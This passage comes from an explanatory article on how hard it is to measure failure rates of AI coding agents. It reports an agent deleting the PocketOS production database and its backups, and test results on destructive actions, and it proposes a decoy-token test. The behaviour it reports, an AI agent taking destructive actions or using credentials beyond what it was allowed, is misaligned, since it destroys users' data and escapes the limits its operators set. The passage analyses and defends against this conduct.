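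The highest of these rates is more than 2,500 times the lowest, although they describe nearly the same incidents. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model could have reached an outside system. The 141,000 transcripts come closest, but the scan was incomplete and some of those runs may have had no connection. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, and one partner had built all four tests. None of the rates would be a sensible estimate for an agent that deploys software.

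Incidents also become public only when someone decides to publish them. Crane's post had been viewed more than 6.8 million times within days, but a company that quietly restores a backup usually has no reason to write about it, and a team whose token was too narrow to delete anything may not even notice that its agent tried. Incident reports therefore describe many missing limits and few that worked, so they are poor evidence of how often limits fail.

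The stated cause of an incident can also change between drafts. According to Nolan, internal Amazon documents about a series of outages in early 2026 first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before a staff meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. The number of AI-related outages someone counts would depend on which version they read.

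Collections of incidents have the same problems and sometimes add their own. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss" and the deletion of all backups, but it is dated 27 April, a day after Crane announced that he had his data back. The entry in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing is more careful, since it refers only to "volume-level backups" and attributes its account of the deletion to reports. News coverage also has errors. Leib calls Cursor a Railway product, and AFP lists the White House among the organizations affected by Claude's actions, apparently because Anthropic wrote that it had briefed the White House. Researchers counting causes should use the first-hand accounts and check them again after a few weeks.

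These reports also can't show whether people would do better than agents. That would require comparing the mistakes people and agents make when they do similar work with the same permissions. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no numbers. Tests can at least compare one model with another. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of results published by Anthropic, gives destructive-action rates of 40–48% for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, and 18–25% for the later Mythos Preview. The testers supplied part of the model's output in advance, so these percentages are not rates for ordinary work.

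A team can estimate a more relevant failure rate by turning an incident into a test. To copy the PocketOS case, it would give its agent a staging task with a credential that doesn't work and leave a decoy token in an unrelated file. The token would grant no access but would record any attempt to use it. If the agent never tried the token in 300 runs, the team could estimate that it would do so less than about 1% of the time in that situation. A single attempt would show that the agent needs to run somewhere with no real tokens to find.
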